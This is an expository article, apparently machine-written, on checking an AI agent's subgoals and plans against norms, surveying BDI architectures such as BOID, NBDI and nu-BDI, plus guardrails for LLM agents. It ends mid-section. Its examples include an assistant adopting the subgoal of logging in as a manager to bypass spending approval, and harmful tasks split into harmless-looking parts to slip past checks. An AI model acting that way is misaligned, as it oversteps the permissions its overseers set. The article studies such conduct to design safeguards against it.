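# Checking an agent's subgoals against norms, and the limits of doing so

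## What does it mean to check an agent's subgoals against norms?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses and carries out actions to achieve goals. Most goals worth giving an agent take more than one action, so the agent breaks them into subgoals. A subgoal is a goal that the agent adopts only because it is a step towards another goal, called its parent goal. A norm is a rule that forbids, requires or permits something, usually with conditions that determine when it starts and stops applying. Checking subgoals against norms means testing each new subgoal before the agent adopts it. If the subgoal would break a norm, the agent must find another way to achieve the parent goal, or stop.

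Much of the vocabulary comes from research on BDI agents, programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, desires (possible goals) and intentions (plans they have committed to). It is easiest to see what a check does in a BDI agent because the subgoals can be read from these records. Agents that run on large language models often keep no such records.

### Goals, plans and the BDI cycle

Suppose Dana, who works in Paris, asks a software office assistant to get her to a meeting in Lyon on Tuesday at nine. To reach this goal, the assistant has to meet two subgoals, getting her a ticket and getting her a hotel room for Monday night. A plan is a recipe for reaching a goal or subgoal. The assistant's plan library may contain two plans for getting the ticket, one that books a flight and one that books a train. When the assistant commits to one of them, that plan becomes an intention.

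*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains why an agent should keep intentions instead of working out the best action afresh at every moment. Rao and Georgeff had air traffic in mind, and their own system was then being tested at Sydney airport. Fresh deliberation at every step takes too long in a world that keeps changing, while an agent that runs every plan to the end will sometimes act on facts that no longer hold. A stored intention lets the agent carry on until something significant changes. Mental terms mean less here than they might suggest, since an agent's beliefs may be just a variable or a database.

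De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, reduce the whole program to a short loop. Spelled out a little and applied to the trip, it goes like this:

1. The assistant perceives. Dana's message arrives.
2. It updates its beliefs: the meeting is on Tuesday at nine, and no manager has approved the spending.
3. It posts the goal "Dana is in Lyon by Tuesday at nine" to a queue of events.
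4. It finds the applicable plans. Each plan in the library has a trigger, which names the goal it serves, and a context condition, which lists what must be true for the plan to make sense. A plan for trips abroad has the right trigger here, but its context condition fails.
5. It selects one applicable plan and turns it into an intention.
6. It executes the next step of that intention. The step may be an action, such as sending an email.
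7. If the step is a subgoal instead, such as "Dana has a ticket", it posts the subgoal to the queue, and the next turn of the loop looks for a plan to achieve it.

An intention is a stack of plans. The plan for a subgoal goes on top of the plan that called for it, so buying a fare is at the top and the trip to Lyon is at the bottom. This affects checking in two ways. First, the parent goal is always on record, so a check can take it into account along with the subgoal, though a memoryless check judges each item alone and ignores it. Second, the agent fills in its plans as it goes, so when it takes on the trip, it has not yet chosen between plane and train.

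The standard loop doesn't test whether the agent ought to take on a goal. De Silva and colleagues list this among the open problems, noting that most BDI languages don't support deliberation about it. A designer who wants a subgoal check has to add one, but can treat a refused subgoal as another kind of failure, which many BDI languages already handle. In those languages, when a plan fails, the agent tries another applicable plan for the same goal, and when none is left it returns to the parent goal and looks for alternatives there.

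### The parts of a norm

A program can check something against a rule only if someone has written the rule down in parts. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) use four parts: the rule's content, the condition that activates it, the condition that ends it, and an identifier. The content specifies whether the rule forbids or requires something, which agents it binds and what it covers, and can include a numerical constraint. In their running example of a flood, agents must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. This prohibition starts when an area becomes unsafe and ends when it is safe again.

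Dana's employer might have the rule that the assistant must not buy a ticket above 500 euros for a trip that no manager has approved. In the notation of Meneguzzi and colleagues, lightly adapted, it reads:

⟨ F_A buy(T, C) ∘ {C > 500}, requested(T), approved(T), n1 ⟩

F marks a prohibition (O would mark an obligation), and A stands for any agent. T is the trip and C is its cost, which the braces restrict to sums above 500. The rule, named n1, applies from when someone requests a trip until a manager approves it. It is an abstract norm, which serves as a template. Dana's request produces a specific norm from it, n1.1, which covers only the Lyon trip. Approval removes n1.1 but leaves the template in place for later requests. If the request and approval arrive together, no specific norm appears, because the agent does not activate a norm whose end condition already holds.

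An obligation needs a deadline to have any force. If the assistant must register every trip with the security office before departure, a departure without registration violates the obligation. A permission mostly serves as an exception to a prohibition. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, treats a prohibition as defeated when another norm permits the same thing under a condition that currently holds, so a rule allowing any fare for an employee stranded abroad would defeat n1 in that case. Alcaraz also describes constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager. A check on the trip also needs such definitions, to settle whether reserving a fare with a stored card counts as buying it.

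Norms can cover actions or states of the world, and the difference affects what a subgoal check can catch. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that the law does not forbid being under the influence of opiates, as a hospital patient on morphine may be, but does forbid some ways of getting into that state. Similarly, norm n1 does not forbid the state "Dana has a ticket", only one way of reaching it, so a check cannot catch a violation until the assistant has a plan that names a purchase and a price. Obligations are even harder to check one subgoal at a time. A forbidden act can be detected as soon as the agent proposes or performs it, but a neglected duty becomes a violation only when its deadline passes, and no single subgoal on the assistant's list shows that "register the trip" is missing.

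### Where a check can sit

An agent can check for norm violations at three points in its loop. A subgoal check runs when the agent posts a goal or subgoal, before it looks for plans. A plan check runs when the agent has candidate plans, just before it chooses one. An action check runs just before each action.

Suppose the assistant finds a flight for 620 euros, and no approval has come through. The subgoal "Dana has a ticket" passes the subgoal check. If the flight plan already contains the fare, a plan check can reject it, leaving the train as the remaining option. If it doesn't, the violation shows up only when the assistant is about to pay, and an action check has to stop it. But if the assistant, lacking an approval, posts the subgoal "log in as the manager", a subgoal check can reject it under a rule against using other people's accounts, before the assistant plans how to get the password.

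*Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorts norm-aware agents by how far ahead they look. An agent in the action class foresees when the action it has just chosen would violate a norm. Most earlier systems belong to this class. An agent in the plan class evaluates a plan before selecting it. Longer plans reach further into the future, so the agent's foresight depends on how the programmer divided up the plans. An agent in the goal class evaluates all the plans it would select in pursuing a goal before committing to that goal. Hübner and colleagues found no earlier work in the goal class and built an agent of that kind, which simulates its own future behaviour.

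The goal class requires more than a test when the agent posts a goal, because that test may simply compare the goal with what the norm forbids, which misses many conflicts. Hübner and colleagues show this with NBDI, an older architecture that compares goals with norms. In their example, the agent's goal is to reach position (40, 50) on a grid, and a norm forbids it from being at (10, 20), which lies in a restricted traffic zone. The two positions differ, so NBDI accepts both the goal and the norm, even if the agent's route runs through the zone. NBDI detects the conflict only when it evaluates plans.

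De Silva and colleagues describe a method, due to Thangarajah and others, that falls between comparing words and simulating everything. It works out in advance which effects every way of achieving a goal must have and which effects only some ways have. The agent can then classify a newly adopted goal as definitely safe, definitely in conflict or possibly in conflict. The method was meant for conflicts between an agent's own intentions, but the same categories would suit norms. For example, "Log in as the manager" is definitely in conflict, while "Dana has a ticket" is only possibly in conflict. In the second case, it is sensible to allow the goal and check again once there is a plan.

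### Blocking and ranking

A blocking check removes the offending item from the agent's options. A ranking check leaves it there and lowers its score. Meneguzzi and colleagues chose to rank, and score each plan as follows:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

In this example, the 620-euro flight has a base utility of 10, because it is quick, and the train has 7. The flight violates one norm, and neither plan fulfils any. With a violation weight of 2, the flight scores 8 and the assistant still buys it. With a weight of 5, the flight scores 5 and Dana takes the train. How strongly a ranked norm constrains the assistant therefore depends on its weight, and a plan with a high enough base utility can outweigh any finite penalty.

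That is a defect for some rules. The argument for ranking is that an agent sometimes cannot reach its goal without breaking a norm, and breaking it may be the better choice. If every area around a flood is unsafe, an agent that blocks any plan with a violation will leave people where they are. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that their scheme can also be made strict. If the base utilities and the fulfilment weight are set to zero, any plan with a negative score contains a violation and can be rejected.

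Many designs mix the two. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes agents that can be set to different attitudes toward rules, an idea from Harders and Inclezan. In both the safe and normal modes, the agent refuses non-compliant actions outright. It then ranks the remaining options, putting expressly compliant actions first in safe mode and shorter plans first in normal mode. In risky mode, the agent disregards the rules but does not try to break them.

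An agent that only blocks impermissible plans can still neglect its obligations. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), an agent starts each plan by checking its beliefs about what is permissible, and does not go ahead if they rule the plan out. The paper treats norms as guard rails rather than motivators, and for that purpose reduces obligations to permissions. An assistant built this way would not buy the forbidden ticket, but the rule about registering trips would never cause it to register one.

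Ranking also requires more than one option. An agent choosing a plan often has several candidates to compare, but it usually considers only one subgoal at a time, because its current plan requires that subgoal. A subgoal check therefore mostly has to pass or block the subgoal.

### Checking early and checking late

Checking early lets an agent find a conflict before it does anything irreversible. If the assistant books a non-refundable hotel room and only then finds that it may not buy any ticket that would get Dana there, the money is lost. An early check can also save wasted effort, as in Hübner and colleagues' example of an agent that travels a long way towards its destination before discovering that the only way on is closed to it. Refusals are easier to explain too. When the assistant posts a subgoal, it has the subgoal, the parent goal and the norm's identifier, so it can report which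 rule stopped it from logging in as the manager to approve Dana's fare. An action check can also give reasons, but a single click on a login button reveals much less about the purpose.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed that an agent quickly filter new options before deliberating about them, discarding any that are incompatible with its existing plans. The filter was meant to save deliberation time, not to enforce norms. They accepted that it would make mistakes: a "leaky" filter lets through options it should stop, and a "clogged" one blocks acceptable ones. They also added an override to bring a discarded option back for consideration when certain problems or opportunities arose. A norm check can make both kinds of mistake. In the 1988 design, a leaked option led to some extra deliberation, whereas a forbidden subgoal that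 leaks through a norm check may lead to a forbidden act.

Early checks have less detail to work with. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy a book, since a credit card would do. A check on the vaguer plan finds no conflict because there isn't one yet. The same is true of Dana's ticket. Predictions also get less reliable the further ahead an agent looks. Hübner and colleagues note that this happens unless the agent has a perfect model of a world that only it changes, which they assume. A fare that was 480 euros when the assistant made its plan may be 620 when it pays. An early check is therefore provisional, and a designer who relies on it alone may miss problems that emerge later, as well as harmful tasks that people have deliberately split into parts that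 each look harmless.

### Agents that keep no list of subgoals

In a BDI agent, a subgoal is a data record, and a programmer can put the check at the line of code that posts it. An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop. At each step it writes text or calls a tool, then reads the result, and there may be no line of code that posts a subgoal. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes the simplest design, in which the model picks each action from the latest feedback without an explicit plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports that many early agents worked this way, greedily choosing one step at a time. Newer designs often separate planning from execution.

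Actions are the easiest thing to check in such an agent because a tool call or a mouse click has a definite form. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and one proposed action, then either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. Plans can also be checked if the agent is designed to produce them. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a verifier that inspects the planner's output before execution begins.

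Checking an agent's subgoals first requires finding them in its text. "I'll need access to the approvals page" may state a subgoal or may be a passing remark, and the program that classifies such sentences, probably another language model, will sometimes be wrong. The agent also may not pursue a subgoal it has written down. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent, using four language models and eight variations of the plan it was told to follow. Agents without an explicit plan fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. Agents with a plan sometimes violated it, although periodic reminders reduced the violations.

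It may become possible to read an agent's subgoals from its internal activity instead of relying on the text it writes. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models writing code, where a goal such as implementing a sorting algorithm breaks down into subgoals such as merging two sorted halves. A lightweight probe on part of the model's internal activity could describe the next subgoal in words. But programming steps are conventional and easy to name, so a method that can read out "merge the two halves" may not be able to read out "log in as the manager".

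## How do norm-aware agents filter their plans?

A BDI agent often has several plans for the same goal, and a norm may rule out some of them. Since about 2001, researchers have designed BDI agents that consider norms when choosing a plan. The designs differ mainly in how they treat a plan that would break a norm. Some remove the plan, some keep it with a warning, and others keep it with a lower score.

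### BOID: rules that compete

BOID takes its name from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen and colleagues presented it in 2001. All four attitudes take the form of if-then rules, and Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate them with an obligation to paint wooden fences white:

isFence, fenceMadeOfWood → fenceIsWhite

The agent starts from a set of facts and applies every rule whose conditions appear among them. It adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats this until nothing new follows. The final set describes what the agent should do, and a planner then works out a schedule.

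Rules can contradict each other, so each has a priority. Usually all rules of one kind share the same priority, with beliefs at the top, and the order of the other kinds determines the type of agent. Neto, da Silva and de Lucena (2011), in *NBDI*, call an agent selfish if its desires override its obligations, and social if its obligations override its desires. Suppose Dana's assistant has a desire rule that selects the fastest ticket for a trip request, which is the 620-euro flight. It also has an obligation rule that limits the fare to 500 euros if the request is unapproved. A social assistant adopts the limit and rejects the flight, while a selfish one adopts the flight and ignores the limit.

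Accounts of BOID disagree about where this filtering happens. Neto and colleagues place it where the agent generates its desires, and BOID's designers titled a 2002 paper "Goal generation in the BOID architecture". Hübner and colleagues put BOID in the action class, among agents that foresee a violation only when they have chosen an action. They don't explain why, but the two accounts are probably compatible. BOID applies obligations early, while goals are forming, but the agent doesn't run a plan forward to see what a goal will involve, and Hübner and colleagues sort agents by how far ahead they look. Dana's conflict appears early only because the desire rule already specifies an expensive flight. If the rule had led to "Dana has a ticket" instead, that goal would not have contradicted the price limit.

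Meneguzzi and colleagues report that BOID has seen little practical use. They attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the amount of computation that more expressive rule languages require, and the difficulty of predicting how a large set of rules will interact. Governatori and Rotolo later built a related framework, BIO, that leaves out desires and has proven bounds on its reasoning time. But its rules cannot contain variables, so it cannot express a general rule about "any fare above 500 euros".

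### Labelling plans and removing them

NoA (Normative Architecture) comes from work that Kollingbaum and Norman began publishing in 2003. As Alcaraz describes it, a NoA agent labels forbidden options instead of excluding them, and it can break a norm deliberately. Dana's assistant would label the flight to show that buying it violates norm n1, and would leave the train without that label. Neto and colleagues nevertheless call NoA agents norm-driven, because the agents' main purpose is to fulfil norms, not to reach goals of their own. Both descriptions can be true if obligations motivate the agent to act and the labels show which norms each way of acting would violate.

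Labeling options that break norms, instead of deleting them, lets the agent compare them when every option breaks some norm. But a label doesn't prevent the agent from choosing an option, so the safety of the design depends on the step that reads the labels and makes the choice.

In 2009, Meneguzzi and Luck introduced Normative AgentSpeak(L), which extends AgentSpeak(L), a widely used belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming language. The agent receives norms as it does any other information about its surroundings, and it can accept or ignore each one. When it accepts a prohibition, it scans its plan library and suppresses any plans that would violate the norm. When it accepts an obligation, it adds a plan to fulfil it. These changes last only while the norm applies, so a suppressed plan becomes available again when the prohibition ends.

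Once a plan is out of the library, the agent cannot pick it for any later subgoal, however deep in a task, so no further test is necessary. But the agent also cannot reconsider in a particular case. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, point out that it cannot decide to violate a norm intentionally, so its only real choice comes when it accepts or ignores the norm. Neto and colleagues object that suppression ignores priorities, so the agent may lose a plan it badly needs, though a designer who wants a hard limit would see that as the purpose of suppression.

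A more serious problem is that the norms are coarse. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, a norm in Normative AgentSpeak(L) can cover either every use of a plan or one very specific use. Norm n1, which forbids fares above 500 euros, fits neither case. Banning the flight plan would also deny Dana a 90-euro flight, while banning the Lyon flight at exactly 620 euros would still let the assistant buy one at 621.

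The agent in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* checks its beliefs about what is permissible before it runs a plan. It infers those beliefs from what people have told it so far, including instructions that conflict. Someone can therefore add an exception later without editing the plans in the agent's library, which is useful because people can rarely list all the exceptions to a rule in advance.

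### NBDI: comparing obedience with desire

In NBDI, a norm can carry rewards for obeying it and punishments for breaking it. The agent uses them to decide which norms to follow, and only then lets the norms influence its choice of goals and plans. It works in three stages:

1. **Review.** The agent checks whether an incoming norm is new and addressed to it, and stores the norm if so. It also updates which stored norms are active.
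2. **Selection.** For each active norm, the agent compares how obeying and breaking it would affect its desires and intentions. It then resolves conflicts between the norms.
3. **Filtering.** An obligation that the agent has decided to obey raises the priority of a matching desire by one, and a prohibition lowers it by one. The agent pursues the desire with the highest priority, then ranks the plans for it in the same way.

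Neto and colleagues deliberately left norms out of the step where the agent generates its desires, because they wanted an autonomous agent that follows a norm only if it decides to.

Their example is a rescue team that has to evacuate aid workers from a dangerous place in bad weather. One norm obliges the team to evacuate the workers, another forbids evacuation in bad weather, and a third forbids using helicopters in bad weather. The rewards are extra troops and helicopters, and the punishments take some away. If each element of a norm counts for one point, the scores are as follows.

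| Norm | Score for obeying | Score for breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate stranded workers | +3 | −1 |
| Do not evacuate in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

Obeying scores higher in every row, so the agent at first intends to obey all three norms. But it cannot both evacuate and not evacuate. Obeying the duty to evacuate and breaking the ban on evacuating gives 3 − 2 = 1, while the reverse gives −1 − 1 = −2. The agent therefore decides to evacuate. The helicopter ban still applies and lowers the priority of plans that use helicopters, so the agent chooses a plan without them.

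These figures do not quite match the published algorithm, in which a punishment that obliges the agent to do something can only raise the score for breaking a norm or leave it unchanged. Breaking the ban on evacuation would then score 0 and obeying it −1, so the agent would decide to break the ban before any conflict came up. It would still end up evacuating without helicopters.

The selection stage is poorly suited to safety rules. When a norm forbids something the agent wants and carries no reward or punishment, obeying it scores −1, because the agent gives up a desire, and breaking it scores 0. The agent will therefore always break it. NBDI suits a society of agents with their own interests and an authority that can punish them, but a designer who writes a rule against logging in as the manager wants the assistant to follow it without needing a reward.

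### N-2APL and N-Jason: deadlines and priorities

Sometimes each plan is acceptable alone, but the agent doesn't have time for all of them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan designed N-2APL, published in 2012, for agents that cannot both achieve all their goals and respect all their norms. Every goal and every sanction (the penalty for breaking a norm) has a priority. The agent looks for a schedule that serves the highest priorities by their deadlines, and drops goals or accepts sanctions when it must.

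Winikoff and colleagues explain that N-2APL ranks one item of a given priority above any number of lower-priority items. Suppose Dana leaves in an hour and has asked for three expense reports, which take 20 minutes each. Registering her trip with the security office takes 40 minutes, so the assistant can finish all three reports only if it skips the registration. If avoiding the sanction for an unregistered trip has the higher priority, the assistant registers the trip and finishes one report. It would do the same even if skipping the registration let it finish thirty reports.

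This kind of filter treats a neglected duty as a scheduling problem, which a test of one plan at a time cannot do. But the designer has to rank all goals and sanctions on one scale, and the agent has to know how long each plan will take. N-2APL also leaves out conditional norms and prohibitions with deadlines, so it could not express n1, which applies only until a manager approves the trip.

N-Jason, which Lee and colleagues published in 2014, applies the same approach to Jason, a common platform for BDI agents. Programmers attach deadlines and priorities to events and plans, and the agent considers active norms when it schedules its intentions. According to Winikoff and colleagues, N-Jason also uses norms to select plans, which N-2APL does not do.

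### ν-BDI: simulating each option

ν-BDI adds numerical constraints to norms to avoid the coarse bans of Normative AgentSpeak(L). *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) describes the first version, in which the agent goes through its plans and annotates each step with the limits that active norms place on it. For a prohibition, it attaches the opposite of the norm's constraint. For example, norm n1 forbids buying a ticket at a cost C > 500, so the step "buy a ticket at cost C" gets the annotation C ≤ 500. A flight at 480 euros satisfies this and one at 620 does not.

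Annotation relies on the norms that are active when the agent annotates the plan. It can miss a norm that the plan itself will activate halfway through. The 2015 version of ν-BDI deals with this by forward simulation, running each plan on a model of the world before choosing:

1. The agent makes a working copy of its beliefs and removes any record of earlier violations.
2. It applies the effects of the plan's first action to the copy.
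3. It updates the norms, activating those whose conditions now hold and removing those that have expired. It also records any norm that the action has fulfilled or violated.
4. It repeats this for each further action, then counts the fulfilments and violations.
5. It scores every option in this way and commits to the one with the highest utility.

An option here is a plan with its blanks filled in, so one plan can produce many options. An option's utility is its base value, adjusted for the norms it fulfils and violates.

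The simulation's accuracy depends on how well the agent knows its actions' effects, and Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that it knows them all and that actions always succeed. Their algorithm also treats subgoals differently from their definitions. Under the definitions, when a plan contains a subgoal, the agent picks a plan for the subgoal and simulates that too, but the published algorithm for counting violations goes through only the action steps. An agent that followed the algorithm literally would not detect a violation inside a subgoal's plan until it posted the subgoal and scored the plans for it, and by then it might already have carried out part of the parent plan.

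### The flood example

Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that helps emergency services during a flood. Of the five areas, numbered 1 to 5, only area 1 is high-risk. When flooding there reaches a medium level, the agent retrieves a plan with three steps: isolate area 1, evacuate its people to area Y, and send emergency services to area 1 from area Z. The plan requires Y to be a lower number than Z, which leaves six ways to choose Y and Z.

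One norm prohibits evacuating people into an unsafe area. The other obliges the agent to send emergency services to a high-risk area once the people are out, and to send them from a nearby area. For area 1, they must come from area 2, 3 or 4.

Neither norm is active at the start. In the model, isolating an area makes the next one unsafe, so the plan's own first step makes area 2 unsafe and activates the ban on evacuating people there. The 2012 annotations would miss this kind of norm. Suppose the agent considers evacuating to area 2 and sending services from area 3. The simulated evacuation moves two people, John and Mary, into area 2, and the agent records a violation. Area 1 is now clear, and the arrival of services from area 3 fulfils the obligation, secures area 1 and makes area 2 safe again, so both norms expire. With one violation and one fulfilment, the option scores 0.

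The table gives the result for all six options. In the "ranking" column, the base value is 0 and both weights are 1. In the "blocking" column, the weight for fulfilments is 0 instead.

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Prohibition | Obligation | Ranking | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 | −1 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 | −1 |
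| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 | 0 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 | −1 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 | −1 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends services from area 4, the only option that complies with both norms.

Four options tie at 0, although two of them put people in an unsafe area and the other two call services from slightly too far away. Most people would think the first mistake much worse, but the formula counts all violations equally. If the best option were unavailable, the agent would have no reason to prefer the milder violation. A designer could fix this by giving each norm its own weight, but would then have to decide how many calls to distant ambulances are as bad as one evacuation into a flood.

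The blocking column applies the strict filter, in which fulfilments earn no points to offset violations. The agent rejects every option with a negative score, which leaves one option in this example. It can also stop simulating an option at the first violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues also suggest letting the agent tolerate a fixed number of violations. With a limit of one, the agent would reject only the option that evacuates people to area 2 and calls services from area 5.

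### Duties that outlast the plan

A neglected obligation becomes a violation only at its deadline, so the simulation detects the violation only if the deadline falls before the plan ends. Otherwise, the agent records neither a fulfilment nor a violation.

In the flood example the obligation does expire in time, because the arrival of services from any area secures area 1. But a shorter plan could isolate area 1, evacuate everyone to area 3 and stop without sending emergency services. Area 1 would remain unsecured and the obligation would stay open, so the agent would count no violation. Under the ranking weights, this plan scores 0 and loses to the best of the six options, which scores 2. The blocking weights remove the points for fulfilment, which were the agent's only incentive to meet an open-ended obligation. Both plans then score 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that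 sends help.

Read literally, the published example also has this problem. The agent's initial beliefs include only one emergency worker, Lee, in area 3. Under the paper's definitions, an action that applies to nobody has no effects. Sending services from area 5 would therefore move no one and leave area 1 unsecured, so the obligation would not expire. The two options that break only the obligation would then pass the strict filter. The published scores make sense only if there are emergency workers wherever the plan requires them.

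Dana's assistant would have the same trouble with the rule about registering trips. The plan to buy a ticket ends days before she leaves, so a simulation of it will never show an unregistered departure. An agent that filters its plans this way also needs a way to turn open duties into goals, as Normative AgentSpeak(L) does by adding a plan for an obligation, or a schedule like N-2APL's. An agent could instead look beyond the current plan to everything a goal will lead it to do, but that requires a larger simulation than ν-BDI's.

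### Changing a plan to comply

All the filters so far have difficulty with a plan that is fine except for one missing step. Taking the train without a ticket breaks a norm, but the sensible response is to buy a ticket rather than give up on trains. Winikoff and colleagues compared earlier designs and found that none could both add such steps and deliberately violate a norm. In 2026 they proposed a method that does both and runs on existing BDI platforms.

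Norm-aware agents treat each norm as a goal with its own small set of plans. For the rule that passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine, one plan is to do nothing and violate the norm, another is to comply by buying a ticket, and a third covers people to whom the rule doesn't apply. The programmer links this goal to the plan for using public transport, at the point where the agent can buy a ticket. When the agent reaches that point, it posts the norm as a subgoal and chooses one of the plans for it.

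Whether the agent buys a ticket or risks a fine depends on its preferences. In one example, a ticket costs 1 unit, and the risk of a fine counts as 1.5. An agent that values spending on public services counts the ticket as 0.5 and buys it. An agent that dislikes such spending counts the ticket as 2 and travels without one. The norm can also affect the choice of transport, because the agent includes the cost of the ticket or the fine when it compares the train with driving.

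The method has trouble with prohibitions on states, such as being on a train without a ticket. To avoid a state, the agent would have to predict which plans lead to it, and BDI platforms don't normally support that. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, in this case boarding without a ticket. They say this often works, though it is not equivalent. The agent may still reach the forbidden state another way, if there is one.

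### What researchers have tested

The literature contains many designs but very few measurements of how well they work. Meneguzzi and colleagues criticise the work on NoA for illustrating the design with simple plans for moving blocks, reporting no tests, and giving no guarantees that its procedures finish or produce correct results. ν-BDI has better guarantees, since the 2015 paper proves several properties of its norms and plans. The paper's introduction promises an empirical evaluation, and its conclusion cites testing to support the claim that ν-BDI needs a reasonable amount of computation. But its evidence is the flood example, and it reports no running times, success rates or numbers of violations. The 2012 version also relied on a scenario, in this case an evacuation, and left a proper testbed to future work.

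Neto and colleagues implemented NBDI and ran it on their rescue scenario, but were still planning an experiment to compare it with other designs. Winikoff and colleagues implemented their commuting example and worked through six situations, including ones where the agent complies with the norm, violates it or drives instead. They also showed that norms could be added or changed without rewriting most of the program. They left larger systems and run-time overhead for future work.

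A worked scenario can show that a mechanism works as intended in a case its designers chose, but not how often it would fail in other cases. Estimating that would require running the same agent on many tasks with and without the filter, and counting the norms it breaks, the goals it fails to reach and the harmless plans it rejects. None of the papers on NBDI, ν-BDI or Winikoff and colleagues' method reports such a comparison or tests the designs against each other. NBDI and ν-BDI both use an evacuation as their main example, but their norms, actions and scoring differ, so the results don't show which would get more people out safely.

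## Can an agent foresee that a goal will lead it to break a norm?

An agent can break a norm while pursuing a goal that complies with every norm. In the traffic zone example from Hübner and colleagues, NBDI accepts the goal because the destination lies outside the zone, even though the route runs through it.

The algorithm Neto and colleagues published tests for conflicts again when the agent chooses a plan, by going through the states each plan lists. How many conflicts this catches depends on how the programmer wrote the plans. If one plan lists every position on the route, the agent finds the conflict before it sets off. But Hübner and colleagues use an agent with very short plans, each of which makes one move and then posts the same goal again. Checking one of these plans covers only the next move, so the agent could travel to the edge of the zone before discovering the problem.

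### Running a copy of the agent

Before it commits to a goal, the agent of Hübner and colleagues checks whether the goal would lead it to break a norm. It makes a copy of itself and lets the copy pursue the goal in a simulated world with a simulated norm system. *Anticipatory Guidance of Plot* (2002) had already described a similar method, in which a component copies a character's beliefs and current goal to predict what the character will do. If the character is about to gossip about Lovisa's infatuation with Niklas, the component can intervene, for example by removing the gossip plan from the character's library.

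The simulation by Hübner and colleagues uses four functions:

- e(s, a) gives the state of the world after the agent takes action a in state s.
- π(s) lists the agent's options in state s, starting with the one it prefers. The list comes from the plan library and ignores norms.
- ρ(p, s) gives the next state of the norm system, if its last state was p and the world is now in state s.
- v(p) is true if norm state p contains a violation.

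The norm system needs its own state because the current state of the world may not be enough to determine whether the agent is breaking a norm. One event can activate a norm and a much later one can violate it, and by then the world may show no trace of the first event.

When the agent gets a new goal, it perceives the current world state s and norm state p, and the simulation proceeds as follows:

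1. If v(p) is true, the simulation stops and reports a failure.
2. If s is the goal, the simulation stops and returns the sequence of states that led there.
3. Otherwise, it takes the first option in π(s), uses e to work out the next world state and ρ to work out the next norm state, and returns to the first step.

The simulation tests for violations before it tests whether the goal has been reached, so reaching the goal by a forbidden last move counts as a failure. Suppose the agent's preferred route enters the traffic zone at step 8 and leaves it at step 14, and the zone is off limits only after step 10. The simulated agent gets through step 10 without a violation, but the simulation stops at step 11 because the agent is still in the zone and the norm is now active.

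*Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the method, without norms, and describes how the copy works. The copy runs the normal reasoning cycle of Jason, the BDI platform, but it gets its perceptions from a simulator and sends its actions there. The copy can't foresee the future itself, so it doesn't make further copies. It always takes its first choice, so there is only one future to compute, and computing time grows linearly with the length of the route.

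If those first choices lead the agent into a loop, the three steps above never end. The 2025 version avoids this by also stopping when the world returns to an earlier state or when time runs out. With a timed norm, the world's state would have to include the time, or the agent would wrongly treat waiting as a loop.

### Finding another way or giving up

If the simulation ends in a violation, the agent searches for a different series of choices from the same plan library. At any point, it can take its second or third option instead of its first. Hübner and colleagues write each alternative as a list of numbers, so ⟨1, 2⟩ means the first option now and the second option at the next state. Among the alternatives that reach the goal without a violation, the agent picks the one with the lowest sum, so it would prefer ⟨1, 2⟩ (sum 3) to ⟨3, 1⟩ (sum 4). This keeps the agent close to the strategy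 its programmer gave it. The search takes far more computation than the simulation because the agent has to consider several options at each state.

If the search finds nothing, the agent drops the goal. The method is therefore a blocking check, and Hübner and colleagues leave deliberate violations to future work. In the 2025 version, a predicted problem produces an ordinary failure event, so a programmer can handle it like any other failed goal.

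Dropping a goal is usually a safe response to a prohibition, but it doesn't always work for an obligation. Hübner and colleagues describe an agent that must visit a portal near its destination before it arrives. Arrival is the deadline, so the agent never violates the norm if it gives up the journey. But if Dana's assistant has to file a report by Friday, dropping some other goal won't get the report filed.

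Looking ahead to the goal helps with some duties that outlast a single plan, such as registering Dana's trip. A simulation of the goal "Dana is in Lyon by Tuesday at nine" continues past her departure, so it would show that the trip was unregistered if the model included her journey. The assistant could then register the trip if its library contains a way to do so. It would still miss a duty that falls due after she arrives, because the simulation stops there.

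### The traffic zone experiment

Hübner and colleagues tried the method on a grid. The agent's library has one plan for each of eight directions, one for waiting and one for having arrived. The agent prefers the move that brings it closest to its destination, and none of its plans mentions norms. The researchers then added a norm that forbids the agent from being in the zone after step 10 and before step 1000.

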